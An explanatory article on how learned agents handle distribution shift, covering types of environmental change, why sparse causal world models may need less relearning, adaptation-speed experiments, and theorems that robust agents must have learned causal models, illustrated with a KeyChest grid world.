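# How well learned agents cope when their environment changes: sparse causal models, retraining speed and deployment without retraining

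## What counts as a distribution shift for a learned agent?

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent learned from and the situations it meets later. Game-playing programs, robots and other systems that learn by trial and error often do worse after a shift, even when the new situation would look easy to a person who knew the old one. One proposed remedy is to give the agent a causal model of its environment with few connections in it. The idea is that a typical change breaks only one or two connections, so the agent should have little to relearn. Whether this works depends a good deal on what changes and on whether the agent can still learn when the change happens.

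### Agents, models and causes

An agent is a program that acts in an environment. The state is the full condition of the environment at a given moment, and the observation is the part or picture of the state that the agent receives. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode (one run from start to finish), though most methods give later rewards somewhat less weight. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it has observed, and training adjusts the policy's parameters to increase the return. The dynamics determine the next state from the current state and the agent's action. Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts what follows from an action and lets the agent plan by trying actions in the model first.

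A world model can be a single large function in which everything at the next step depends on everything now. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable only to the variables it directly affects. The part of a causal model that sets one variable from its direct causes is that variable's mechanism. A sparse causal model is a world model in which each variable depends on only a few others. Sparsity depends on choosing the right variables. *CauseOccam* (Volodin, 2021) gives the example of CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart. One image observation has 720,000 pixel values, and the next value of a pixel may depend on all of them, but four variables are enough to describe the same motion.

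An intervention changes one or more mechanisms and leaves the others as they were. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) distinguish hard interventions, which fix a variable at a set value, from soft ones, which replace the rule that determines its value. They model changes in an agent's environment as interventions, but acknowledge that some changes do not fit this description.

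### A small grid world

Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) built a small game called KeyChest for *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*. A player moves over a board with food, keys, chests, a button and a lamp. Health falls at every step and the episode ends when it reaches zero, so the player has to keep eating. Opening a chest requires a key and gives a reward. The button switches the lamp on and off, which gives no reward.

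The arrows run roughly as follows. The action and the player's position determine the next position. Health depends on its previous value, which the game reduces a little each step, and on whether the player has reached food. Food also depends on the player, because it disappears when eaten. The number of keys rises when the player reaches a key and falls when a chest opens. A chest opens only if the player is standing at it with a key, and the opened chest has an arrow to the reward. The lamp depends on its previous state and on whether the player is at the button.

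The missing arrows matter as much as the ones that are there. For instance, no arrow runs from keys to health. But in two of the three versions of the game that Volodin and colleagues tried, the player usually had a key by the time it reached food, and the signal for food was noisy. Models fitted to data from a random player, or from a player trained on the game's own reward, nearly always had a false arrow from keys to health. They predicted that eating restores health only if the player holds a key. This mistake does almost no harm while the board stays the same. If someone moves the food away from the keys, the model will wrongly predict that a hungry player with no key gains nothing by eating.

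The solution was to have the player open a chest, which uses up the key, before eating. Volodin and colleagues also call this an intervention, because the player deliberately sets a variable to test a causal arrow. In discussions of distribution shift, the word more often means a change from outside the agent.

### Four kinds of change

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides a single step of interaction into parts that can change separately. Four of these parts belong to the environment, and KeyChest has a simple version of each.

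Suppose first that food restores half as much health as before. This change of dynamics alters only the mechanism that sets health. The arrows in the causal graph stay the same, because health has the same causes and only the size of one effect is different. The best policy may change much more than the model does. A player that could once cross the board to a distant chest might now starve on the way, so it would have to plan its whole route around meals. An agent that has only a policy, and no world model to repair, has to find the new behaviour some other way.

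Now suppose that chests become worthless. The mechanism that sets the reward changes, and the arrow from opened chests to the reward disappears. Everything the agent knows about walking, eating and unlocking is still true, but it will keep using keys to open chests until it learns otherwise or someone tells it. Richens and Everitt call a change to the objective, like this one, a task shift, and reserve the term domain shift for changes to the environment.

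A change of observation alters the mechanism that maps the state to the observation, so the game looks different but works the same way. In the original drawings, food is green and keys are blue. If the two colours are swapped, an agent that works from the picture may walk to a key when it needs food, but an agent that receives each object's coordinates directly will be unaffected.

Papers disagree on whether a change of colour is a change in observation or in the starting state. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the player gets past obstacles to reach a coin, and treats a new background colour as a change in the observation part of the world model. Wibowo and colleagues count colours that stay fixed during an episode as part of the starting state, and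 keep the observation category for changes such as a moved camera. Both classifications are consistent, and the choice between them depends on whether colour is one of the state variables. In KeyChest's causal graph it is not, so recolouring the board is a change of observation.

The last of the four, a new layout, changes only the mechanism that sets the first state of each episode. The rules of the game stay the same, so a correct world model is still correct on the new board. A policy that amounts to a memorised route fails, and so does a model with a mistake that didn't show on the old board, like the false arrow from keys to health.

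Some apparent shifts are not changes in the environment. A player's health falls at every step unless the player eats, but the rule that lowers it stays the same. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one cell per step. The scene keeps changing, but the dynamics stay the same until someone replaces the rule of movement. The agent's own learning can also take it to new places without altering the environment. Wibowo and colleagues do add a fifth part, on the agent's side, for cases where the same policy runs differently, for example because cheaper hardware rounds its numbers.

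Other changes add new variables rather than only altering a mechanism. For example, the harder levels of CoinRun contain enemies that the easy levels lack. The equivalent in KeyChest would be a thief who steals keys. No existing variable represents the thief, so the graph needs a new one, which is why Yang and colleagues treat this case separately from distribution shift. Richens and Everitt likewise list a change in the set of variables among the shifts that are not naturally described as interventions.

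An experimenter who made a change on purpose can easily classify it. This is harder for an agent that notices only that its score has dropped. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts on the left in 70% of episodes and uses a camera to see which side it is on. If that share falls to 30% and someone mirrors the camera at the same time, the agent still sees "left" in 70% of episodes. It can discover that both mechanisms have changed only by moving and watching what happens. Wibowo and colleagues leave the general problem of tracing a shift to its source open for further research.

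### Learning through the change, or frozen before it

In an online shift, the environment changes while the agent can still collect experience and update its parameters. In an offline shift, the agent is deployed with fixed parameters in an environment that differs from the one that produced its training data. If KeyChest's food weakens halfway through training, the player starves in some episodes, and training updates its parameters in response. If the food weakens after training has ended, a player with no memory between episodes will keep starving at the same rate however many episodes it plays.

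An agent can still change its behaviour when its parameters are fixed. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that take a record of their recent actions and rewards as input and can adjust their behaviour in response, without updating their parameters. Such an agent can adapt even if the environment changes several times during deployment, but this is difficult because part of the record may predate the last change. Other agents make small temporary updates while in use. Because of these intermediate cases, the distinction between online and offline shift is clear only at the extremes.

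Offline shift is also easy to confuse with offline reinforcement learning, which means learning a policy from a fixed set of logged experience without acting in the environment. "Offline" there describes where the training data came from. An agent that learned by acting in its environment can still meet an offline shift if it is frozen before the environment changes, and an agent trained on logs can keep learning once it starts to act.

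Researchers in offline reinforcement learning add to the confusion because they often use "distributional shift" for a problem that needs no change in the environment. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this problem from a change in the environment itself. The first problem is a gap in coverage, where the learned policy visits states that the logged data hardly cover. For example, a policy might be trained on a log of KeyChest games by a cautious player who always picked up a key before eating. If the policy heads straight for the food, it reaches situations about which the log contains almost nothing, even though the game hasn't changed. In the second case, the environment differs from the one behind the log, for instance because food has become weaker. Only this second case is an offline shift in the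 sense given above.

More logs from the original game would fill a gap in coverage if they came from less cautious players. They would not help if food had become weaker, because they would only add evidence for a rule that no longer holds. A simple check is to run the frozen policy in the original environment before trying it in the new one. A policy that already does badly there has a problem that the change did not cause.

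One of the two problems can also cause the other. Weaker food leaves the player low on health more often, and a log of well-fed players has few examples of how to act in that state. This is part of why frozen agents lose performance.

### Drop, recovery and final level

Judging how well an agent copes with change requires three quantities: how far performance drops straight after the change, how quickly it recovers, and what level it finally reaches. Average return is a poor substitute for them. Suppose two agents each earned 10 per episode before a change. Over the next hundred episodes, the first earns 2 per episode for fifty episodes and then 10 again, while the second falls to 6 and stays there. Both average 6. If the environment then stays the same, the first agent is better, but if it keeps changing every fifty episodes with the same effect each time, the first agent never gets above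 2. Run and Ding object to average return for much the same reasons. They also want to see how competent the agent was before the change, since an agent that never learned to open chests loses nothing when chests become worthless.

The immediate drop in performance can be measured under both online and offline shift. Wibowo and colleagues measure it as the difference between the last result before the change and the first result after it, when the agent has not yet learned from the new conditions. For a frozen agent with no memory, the drop is the full effect of the shift. For an agent that keeps learning, the drop may matter less than the recovery time, which is the experience needed to get back to a stated level of performance.

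Regret, the return an agent loses compared with the best possible policy in the same environment, measures its final performance more fairly than a comparison with its old return does. If food restores less health, even a perfect player may open fewer chests than before, so an agent that settles below its old return may have learned everything there was to learn. The old return is even less useful when the reward changes, because the two returns are then in different units. In one of their own grid-world experiments, Wibowo and colleagues cut the reward for reaching the target from 10 to 1 and tracked the share of episodes in which the agent succeeded, which keeps its meaning when the rewards change.

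## Why should a sparse causal model need less relearning after a change?

An agent that keeps learning after a change should recover sooner if most of its world model is still right. If a causal model has a separate part for each mechanism in the environment, a change to one mechanism makes only one part wrong, and the agent can leave the others as they are.

### One factor for each mechanism

A model of several variables has to assign a probability to every combination of their values. A causal graph lets it build this joint distribution out of smaller pieces. For variables X1 to Xd, the formula is

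P(X1, …, Xd) = P(X1 | parents of X1) × … × P(Xd | parents of Xd)

where a variable's parents are its direct causes. Each factor is one mechanism. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, write a changed environment as the same product with some factors replaced. If only the mechanism for X1 changes, the new distribution is

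P\*(X1, …, Xd) = P\*(X1 | parents of X1) × P(X2 | parents of X2) × … × P(Xd | parents of Xd)

and only the first factor is new. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2022), in *Variational Causal Dynamics*, use the same pair of formulas for a world model. There, the variables belong to the next time step, and their parents are the action and the variables of the current step.

A sparse causal model needs less relearning only if one mechanism can change without disturbing the rest. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) call this assumption the principle of independent causal mechanisms in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*. Under this principle, no mechanism influences another or carries information about it. In their example, weather stations stand at different altitudes in Austria and Switzerland, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both countries. A model that stores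 the distribution of altitudes and the distribution of temperature given altitude can keep the second part when it moves from Austria to Switzerland. A model that instead stores the distribution of temperatures and the distribution of altitude given temperature would fit the Austrian data just as well, but neither part would carry over.

Under the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, proposed by Schölkopf and colleagues, small changes in a distribution usually leave some causal factors unchanged. The hypothesis covers only small changes and allows exceptions. Independence alone would not justify a stronger claim, because independent mechanisms can all change at once. Perry and colleagues' formal version requires only that at least one mechanism changes and at least one does not. A change to nine of ten mechanisms therefore counts as sparse, even though an agent would still have to relearn almost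 everything.

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* that there are two kinds of sparsity. The graph can have few arrows, and a change can affect few mechanisms. The number of mechanisms affected determines how many parts of the model need relearning, while the number of arrows into each variable determines how big each part is. If every variable has ten possible values and the model stores its mechanisms as tables, a variable with one parent needs 90 free numbers and a variable with three parents needs 9,000.

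### Two variables with ten values each

Bengio and colleagues tested the argument on the smallest possible case, a cause A and its effect B. One model stores P(A) and P(B | A). The other stores P(B) and P(A | B), as if B were the cause. Either model can represent any joint distribution of the two variables, so data from a single distribution cannot show which direction is right. A difference between the models appears only when the distribution changes.

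Their example is rain and open umbrellas, with numbers added here for illustration. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and a person opens an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. The causal model stores these three numbers. The reversed model stores the same facts as the umbrella being open on 26% of days, and rain falling on 69% of the days with an open umbrella and 3% of the others. If the climate changes so that it rains on half of all days, the causal model only needs to correct the 20%, while the reversed model needs to correct all three of its numbers, to 50%, 90% and 10%.

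If A and B each take ten values, P(A) has 9 free parameters, because the tenth probability follows from the other nine. P(B | A) has ten rows of 9, which makes 90. The causal model therefore has 99 free parameters, and so does the reversed model, which consists of P(B) and P(A | B). If only P(A) changes, the causal model has to update 9 parameters, while the reversed model generally has to update all 99. The saving is much smaller if P(B | A) changes instead, because the causal model may then have to update 90. Perry and colleagues proved that, barring exact coincidences, a change to either causal mechanism alters both parts of the reversed model.

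The other 90 parameters stay where they are, even though the agent doesn't know which mechanism changed, because the updates to a mechanism that is already right cancel on average. Both models learn by gradient steps, so each new example pushes the parameters in the direction that would have made the example more probable. The logarithm of an example's probability is a sum with one term per mechanism, and each mechanism's parameters are pushed only by their own term. In the umbrella example, with the parameters that Bengio and colleagues use, a rainy day with an open umbrella pushes the 90% up with a gradient of 0.1, and a rainy day without one pushes it down with a gradient of 0.9. If the 90% is right, there are nine days of the first kind for every one of the second, so the pushes cancel. This holds in general because the average push on a correct mechanism is the derivative of the sum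 of its probabilities, which is always 1, so the derivative is zero.

A mechanism needs no relearning in this way only if the model learned it correctly before the change, the model has the right parents for it, and the mechanism did not change. Even then, single examples still move the parameters, but these movements average to zero.

Bengio and colleagues argue that having fewer parameters to learn makes learning faster, citing results in learning theory that the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. To test this in simulations, they trained both models on plenty of data, changed P(A) at random, and let the models learn from the new distribution one example at a time. Over 10,000 runs with ten values per variable, the causal model typically adapted faster. The gap was widest within the first 10 to 20 examples, and eventually the two models predicted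 equally well.

The causal model recovered sooner, but it didn't reach a better final level. Its initial drop was no smaller either, because the two models made identical predictions until they began to learn from the change. An agent with frozen parameters would therefore not have this advantage.

### Using speed to find the cause

Bengio and colleagues then reasoned that if the correct model adapts fastest, a learner that doesn't know the direction of a causal arrow can infer it by trying both directions and seeing which one adapts faster.

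The learner starts with a belief, say 50%, that A causes B. A change occurs, and both models learn from a short run of new examples. Each model's score is the product of the probabilities it gave to the examples, each taken just before the model learned from that example. A model that adapts quickly soon gives the new examples high probabilities, so its score is higher. The learner's loss is the negative logarithm of the two scores' average, weighted by its belief. (Bengio and colleagues call this loss regret, but it measures poor prediction and has nothing to do with lost return.)

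Gradient descent on this loss moves the belief towards the one Bayes' rule gives. Suppose the causal model's score is four times the other's. Bayes' rule would raise a belief of 50% to 80%, but one gradient step of size 1 raises it to about 57%. The learner repeats the procedure after each new change. In the simulations, the belief in the correct direction went from 50% to nearly 100% within 500 changes, whether the variables had 10 values or 100. A version with neural networks and a separate belief for each possible arrow needed only 50 to 100 changes.

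The method needs the right variables. Bengio and colleagues also tested it with A and B rotated, so that the learner observed two mixtures of them. When the mixtures are equal, neither causal direction has an advantage. In this simple experiment, the learner could find both the correct rotation angle and the causal direction, because the right variables also made adaptation faster.

However, all of their experiments on cause and effect changed the cause, which is the case where the parameter count most favours the causal model.

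### Distance instead of a count

Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, questioned the step from counting parameters to speed. The usual guarantees for gradient descent on a stream of examples do not depend on how many parameters have to move. They depend on how far the parameters have to go. After T examples, the expected gap between the model's predictions and the new distribution is at most

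(D / c + c B²) / (2 √T)

where D is the squared distance from the old parameters to the nearest ones that fit the new distribution, c sets the step size, and B is a limit on the size of the pushes. B is the same for the causal and the reversed model, so the difference between them is in D. With the value of c that makes the bound smallest, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy is proportional to D. This is a guarantee about the worst case, and actual learning could be faster, so Le Priol and colleagues also checked by simulation that a greater distance went with slower learning. It did.

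When the cause changes, distance and count both favor the causal model. If each variable has K values, D is at least K times as large for the reversed model as for the causal one. The parameters are essentially logarithms of probabilities, and Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so a change to P(A) adds the same correction to every row of P(A | B). The causal model makes that correction once, while the reversed model makes it in each of K rows. With ten values, D is therefore at least ten times as large for the reversed model, which is close to the 99-to-9 ratio of the counts.

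They agree much less well about changes to the effect. Le Priol and colleagues considered a change that cuts the arrow, so that B follows some new distribution whatever A is. The causal model is then closer to its target only if the new distribution is near enough to a certain point determined by the old distribution. Otherwise the reversed model is closer. In the extreme case, A and B were unrelated from the start. P(A | B) is then just P(A), which is still correct after the change, so the reversed model only has to change the 9 numbers in P(B). The model with an arrow from A to B has to change all 90 numbers in P(B | A), although every row gets the same correction. It has more to change because it includes an arrow that should not be there. A model with no arrow between A and B would also have only 9 numbers to change, so this case favours sparse graphs even though it counts against the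 A-to-B model.

The simulations used 20 values per variable and 100 random starting distributions of each type. The table gives parameter counts for ten values per variable, as before, and simulation results for the type of starting distribution that Bengio and colleagues used.

| What changes | Parameters to move, causal model | Parameters to move, reversed model | Faster in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
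| The distribution of the cause | 9 | 99 | Causal |
| Every row of the effect's table, so that the effect no longer depends on the cause | 90 | 99 | Reversed |
| One row of the effect's table | 9 | 99 | No significant advantage for the causal model |

The last row is the strongest evidence against explaining the causal model's advantage by parameter count. The counts are the same as in the first row, and Le Priol and colleagues even changed the effect's distribution for the most common value of the cause, to make the change easier to detect. But the two distances are similar, and the advantage disappears.

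The causal model's advantage after changes to the cause was larger than the reversed model's advantage after changes to the effect, so the causal model was still faster on average over equal numbers of both. This did not hold for starting distributions in which each row put most of its probability on a few values. With those, the causal model had a slight advantage after changes to the cause and none after changes to the effect, and there was no clear difference on average. For continuous, normally distributed variables, the causal model similarly had a slight advantage in one case and equal speed in the other.

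This undermines speed as a test for causal direction. The learner's belief converges on whichever model predicts better while adapting, so it may settle on the wrong direction if most changes fall on effects. The argument about relearning holds up better, because mechanisms that are correct and unchanged still receive updates that average zero, whatever happens elsewhere. But this doesn't guarantee that a model with fewer parameters to change will adapt faster. Later comparisons fit this weaker claim. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) reports that causal models adapted only slightly faster than other structured models, though their updates stayed concentrated in the modules that had changed and they overfitted less over repeated steps. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) applies the same distance measure to models with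 a sensitive attribute. It finds that the two directions tie when only that attribute's distribution changes, and that the causal direction is closer in other cases, though one of these results holds only under a stated condition.

### One change in KeyChest, and then many

For an agent's world model, a more realistic alternative to the sparse causal model is one with too many arrows, rather than one with its arrows reversed. The model predicts the next step from the current one, so time fixes the direction of the arrows, at least if no variable affects another within the same step, as Lei and colleagues assume.

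Suppose KeyChest's food starts restoring half as much health as before, so only the health mechanism changes. Suppose also that health has ten levels and the model stores the mechanism as a table, with one row for each combination of current health and whether the player reaches food. The change affects at most the ten rows in which the player reaches food, which contain 90 free numbers. A needless arrow from keys to health adds separate rows for players with and without a key, so the model has 180 numbers to relearn. Another needless arrow from the lamp raises this to 360. If the models with extra arrows have a separate part for each variable, the change still affects only their health predictions, but they need to see meals with and without a key, and with the lamp on and off, before they have corrected every row. The sparse model uses all meals at the same level of health to correct a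 single row.

The amount of relearning also depends on how the model represents the rule. If its formula for health uses one number for the value of a meal, only that number has to change.

False arrows can cause relearning even when no rule has changed. Volodin and colleagues describe a false arrow from keys to health. A model with this arrow will have to relearn health if someone moves the food away from the keys. The health mechanism is the same, but the model fails the condition about having the right parents, so its parameters change with the layout.

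Now suppose the game runs two ticks per action instead of one, and repeats the action on each tick. The player moves two cells at a time and loses health twice as fast. Pressing the button switches the lamp and then switches it back. The player may also collect a key and open a chest in a single step. Only one setting changed, but almost all of the model's mechanisms are now wrong, so having a separate part for each mechanism saves very little relearning.

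A different choice of variables would make the same change sparse. If the model had a variable for the number of ticks, with arrows to all the others, only that variable's mechanism would have changed. But an agent that had played at only one speed would have had no data to learn how the number of ticks affects the other variables.

### When do few mechanisms change?

One reason to expect sparse changes, according to Bengio and colleagues, is that an agent can seldom influence many causal variables at once. This is plausible when someone moves an object or replaces a part, but less so when a software update rewrites many rules together. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025), a conceptual paper, likewise treats sparse change as a premise separate from the independence of mechanisms. In its example, the lighting changes, and a model that stores shape and illumination separately has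 to update only the illumination. The two-tick game shows why the premises need to be separate. Its rules for health and for the lamp could each change without the other, but the new setting changes both.

*Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) studies hidden common causes like that setting. It separates changes in the full set of mechanisms, including those of hidden variables, from the changes that are visible when some variables are unobserved. Changes in the full set may be sparse and independent while the visible changes come in groups, so variables whose mechanisms repeatedly appear to change together are a reason to suspect a hidden common cause. An agent could use the same clue to look for a missing variable. The paper assumes that each mechanism differs between two contexts with a probability below one half. This is a mild requirement, since it allows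 ten mechanisms to each change with probability 0.4, which would mean four changes on average.

One changed mechanism can also be mistaken for many. *Causal Network Discovery from Interventional Count Data with Latent Linear DAGs* (2026) describes a linear model of genes in which altering the mechanism of a single gene can shift the average activity of many genes downstream. In KeyChest, weaker food makes players die sooner, carry fewer keys and open fewer chests on average, though only the rule for health has changed. An agent therefore has to check whether each variable still depends on its parents as the model predicts, because it can't judge how much of the model is wrong from how many averages have shifted.

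None of this work shows how often changes outside the laboratory are sparse. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), for example, assumes sparse changes by giving each mechanism a low expected probability of changing in any new domain. Whether changes are sparse in the simulated environments used to test agents is a separate question.

How much an agent must relearn at once also depends on how often it updates its model. Perry and colleagues observe that two environments may differ in only a few mechanisms, while a large collection of environments, taken together, differs in nearly all of them. The same applies to one environment that keeps changing. An agent that updates its model after every change might have one mechanism to relearn each time, but an agent that updates only after twenty changes could find that hardly any of its old model still holds.

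## Must an agent that copes with many shifts have learned a causal model?

Richens and Everitt proved that, for a certain class of tasks, an agent can't do well under a wide range of shifts without causal knowledge. This wasn't obvious, because large neural networks handle many different tasks even though nobody has built a causal graph into them. Nor does it follow from the advantage of sparse causal models, which may leave an agent with little to relearn after a change but could be helpful without being necessary.

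### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem concerns an agent that makes one decision after observing some of the environment's variables. Its utility depends on the decision and on some of the variables, possibly including ones it has not observed. A shift is an intervention on the environment. The agent knows which shift has occurred and must choose a policy without practising under the new conditions.

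If the agent's regret never exceeds a small amount δ under any shift, someone who knows the payoff rule and sees which policy the agent chooses after each shift can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment. The model covers every variable that affects the payoff, directly or indirectly, even if the agent never observes it. The errors in the model's probabilities grow at most in proportion to δ, and the model is exact if the agent's policies are optimal. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies whose regret grows in proportion to the model's errors.

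The family of shifts has to be very large. It includes every change that remaps a variable's values without regard to the other variables, such as fixing the variable at one value, adding 1 to it, or swapping true and false. It also includes random mixtures of these changes, and cases where the agent loses some of its observations. The agent has to cope with such changes to all the environment's variables, including hidden ones.

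The theorem also assumes that no single policy is best in every version of the environment. Otherwise, an agent could follow that policy everywhere without knowing anything about its surroundings.

Finally, the agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its payoff. A program that labels photographs satisfies this assumption because the label does not change what is in the photograph, but a KeyChest player violates it because each move changes the player's position and perhaps its health.

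Even under these assumptions, the theorem covers almost all environments, not all. The exceptions require a numerical coincidence. For example, a variable might change the spread of the payoff but leave its average exactly the same. The best decision would then be the same for every value of that variable, so nothing about the variable could be learned from the agent's choices.

### A bet that reveals a probability

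The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a bet pays 1 for correctly guessing X, which is 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. The agent knows this probability, but an experimenter watching the agent does not. Before each bet, the experimenter announces a shift in which she will force X to 0 with probability q and otherwise leave it alone.

X is now 1 with probability 0.8(1 − q), and an optimal agent guesses 1 as long as this is more than one half, which means q is below 0.375. The experimenter tries many values of q and sees the guess flip at 0.375. She knows that X must be equally likely to be 0 or 1 at that point, so she divides 0.5 by 1 − 0.375 and recovers the probability 0.8 without seeing X or a payoff.

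Now suppose the agent's regret can be as high as 0.1. The average payoffs of the two guesses differ by |1.6(1 − q) − 1|, which is at most 0.1 when q is between 0.3125 and 0.4375. The agent can make either guess in this range, so its guess can flip anywhere within it, and the experimenter's estimate can be anything from about 0.73 to 0.89. If the allowed regret is 0.05, the estimate must lie between about 0.76 and 0.84. If it is 0.5, the agent doesn't need to know anything about X, because guessing by coin toss never loses more than 0.5 on average.

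The bet also shows why the family of shifts has to be large. Suppose the experimenter can only set q to 0.1 or 0.9. An agent that guesses 1 when q is 0.1 and 0 when q is 0.9 makes the best guess both times as long as X's original probability is at least 0.56. It could believe that probability was 0.6 or 0.99 and do equally well. Richens and Everitt expect that agents that cope with fewer shifts still reveal some causal knowledge, but their theorem does not establish how much.

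### From one probability to a graph

The same method works with a second variable, W, which is 1 two thirds of the time. If W is 1, X is 1 with probability 0.9, and if W is 0, X is 1 with probability 0.6. The overall probability that X is 1 is still 0.8. When the experimenter fixes W at 1 and repeats the procedure, the guess flips at q = 0.44. When she fixes W at 0, it flips at q = 0.17. From these two values of q she recovers the probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, and because they differ, she knows W affects X. She can also work out how often W is 1, because only a share of two thirds gives an average of 0.8.

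If the arrow ran from X to W instead, the two variables could be just as strongly correlated, but fixing W would not affect X, so the guess would flip at 0.375 both times. The agent therefore has to know more than the correlation between X and W to bet well after both kinds of intervention.

When there are more variables, the experimenter fixes all the others while she changes W, so that W can affect X only through a direct arrow. She then moves on to the causes of W. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* describes the same idea as an induction that starts at the payoff and works back through its causes. The experimenter can't learn about variables that don't affect the payoff, even through what the agent observes, because the agent has no reason to take them into account.

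Regret makes weak arrows hard to detect. With regret of up to 0.1, the estimate of 0.9 can range from 0.82 to 1, and the estimate of 0.6 from 0.55 to 0.67. These ranges do not overlap, so the experimenter can still detect the arrow from W to X. If the true probabilities were 0.8 and 0.75, the ranges would overlap and the experimenter might miss the arrow. Richens and Everitt include an arrow only when the error bounds rule out any other explanation, so their reconstructed graph has no false arrows but may lack some weak ones.

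### A test on simulated agents

Richens and Everitt tried this procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden binary variables, an arrow between them in one direction or the other, and an agent with two decisions to choose from. The agents were simulated rather than trained. The program calculated the best decision after each shift, and if the other decision also kept regret within the limit, it chose between them at random.

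When the allowed regret was 30% of the pre-shift difference in average payoff between the two decisions, the procedure still found the right direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is good evidence that the reconstruction tolerates fairly large mistakes by the agent, at least with two variables. The experiment didn't test whether training produces agents with low enough regret, because none of its agents had to learn anything.

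The theorem limits what training can achieve. Suppose a program learns to diagnose a disease from a symptom, using records from a single hospital. Without further assumptions, nobody can tell from these records whether the disease causes the symptom or the symptom causes the disease. No training method can then guarantee low regret under all the shifts in the family, because the experimenter could use the resulting program to work out the causal direction, which the data did not determine. Records of symptoms from the changed hospital, even without diagnoses, could in principle supply the missing information.

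### Agents that change their environment

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, dropped the assumption that an agent's decisions don't affect its environment. They proved that agents that adapt to distribution shifts must have learned a causal model even when their actions affect the variables that influence their payoff.

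*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), a workshop paper, gives an algorithm for reconstructing the model and illustrates it with a small example. An agent's action affects a variable B, B may affect a variable A, and the payoff is 1 if the action matches A. The action can therefore influence the variable it has to match. If the experimenter forces B to 0, the action can no longer affect A, and the problem becomes much like the bet on X. She then forces A to 1 with increasing probability until the agent's best action changes, which happens at 2/7. This shows that A is 0 with probability 0.7 when B is 0. The same procedure with B forced to 1 gives a probability of 0.1, so B affects A.

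The workshop version drops one assumption but adds several others. It requires optimal policies and leaves the case of agents with some regret to future work. The experimenter must already know which variables the action directly affects and the probability tables of those variables. The payoff must also depend directly on the action, and no single action can be best for every fixed setting of the other variables in the payoff.

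This last condition excludes many ordinary tasks. Ceriscioli and Mohan use a garden sprinkler as an example of an action that affects the environment. Suppose the reward is 1 for wet grass, minus a small penalty for using water. Once someone has fixed the state of the grass, leaving the sprinkler off is always better, so the condition fails. KeyChest doesn't meet the condition either, because its reward depends on opened chests and not directly on the action. Agents in these tasks may still need causal knowledge, but this version of the proof does not show that they do.

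The workshop paper also covers tasks with many steps, by applying the algorithm to two consecutive steps and treating the earlier action as one more variable in the environment. Two steps are enough if the dynamics stay the same over time, but they can give a misleading result if the dynamics change. For instance, an irrigation system observed on two days in the rainy season may seem to have no effect on the soil, because the soil is already saturated. When the dynamics change, the experimenter generally needs the agent's optimal policies for each period separately. The algorithm's running time also grows exponentially with the number of variables, so it would be hard to use on a large environment even with a perfect agent.

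*Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the argument to several agents that share an environment. The experimenter needs optimal policies from only one agent and treats the others' behaviour as part of the environment. Once she has the causal model, she can compute the best policies for the others too. In the paper's example, she can discover by studying the first agent alone that a variable the second agent observes is irrelevant to their shared payoff.

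### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem requires little of an agent's internal workings. In the bet, one agent might store the number 0.8 and calculate its guess from the announced q, while another might only have the rule "guess 1 if q is below 0.375". The experimenter can recover 0.8 from either, which is why Richens and Everitt call a robust agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. But the second agent has no component that represents the probability of X. If a correct guess of 1 now paid 2, the right threshold would be about 0.58. The old rule contains enough information to calculate this, but the agent may be unable to do so.

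Researchers sometimes find an explicit model. Richens and Everitt cite work on a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered it, the predicted moves changed to match. But this is one network, and the theorem does not imply that other robust agents will have a model that is as easy to find.

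The theorem also doesn't imply that a robust agent will relearn quickly, because it concerns what an agent knows before a shift that it has been told about, not how much work it takes to update that knowledge. Suppose a third agent stores a table with a separate guess for each of 1,000 evenly spaced values of q. Its choices are as good as those of the agent that stores 0.8, so the theorem applies to both. Now the probability of X falls permanently to 0.6 and nobody tells the agents. The agent that stores the probability has to correct one number, while the agent with the table has to change about 208 entries, those for values of q between 0.167 and 0.375.

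The learned model need not be sparse. If every variable in the environment depends on many others, an agent with very low regret must have information about all but the weakest of those dependencies. Richens and Everitt describe the reconstructed model as sparse when the agent has some regret because their procedure leaves out arrows it cannot confirm, though the agent may well have learned them.

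Agents outside the laboratory seldom know which shift has occurred, but Richens and Everitt argue that their conclusion still holds, because this knowledge only makes the task easier. An agent that copes with unannounced shifts could also cope with announced ones by ignoring the announcement, so it needs at least as much causal knowledge. This is a good answer about what an agent must know, but an agent facing an unannounced shift also has to find out what changed, and the theorem does not estimate how many observations that takes.

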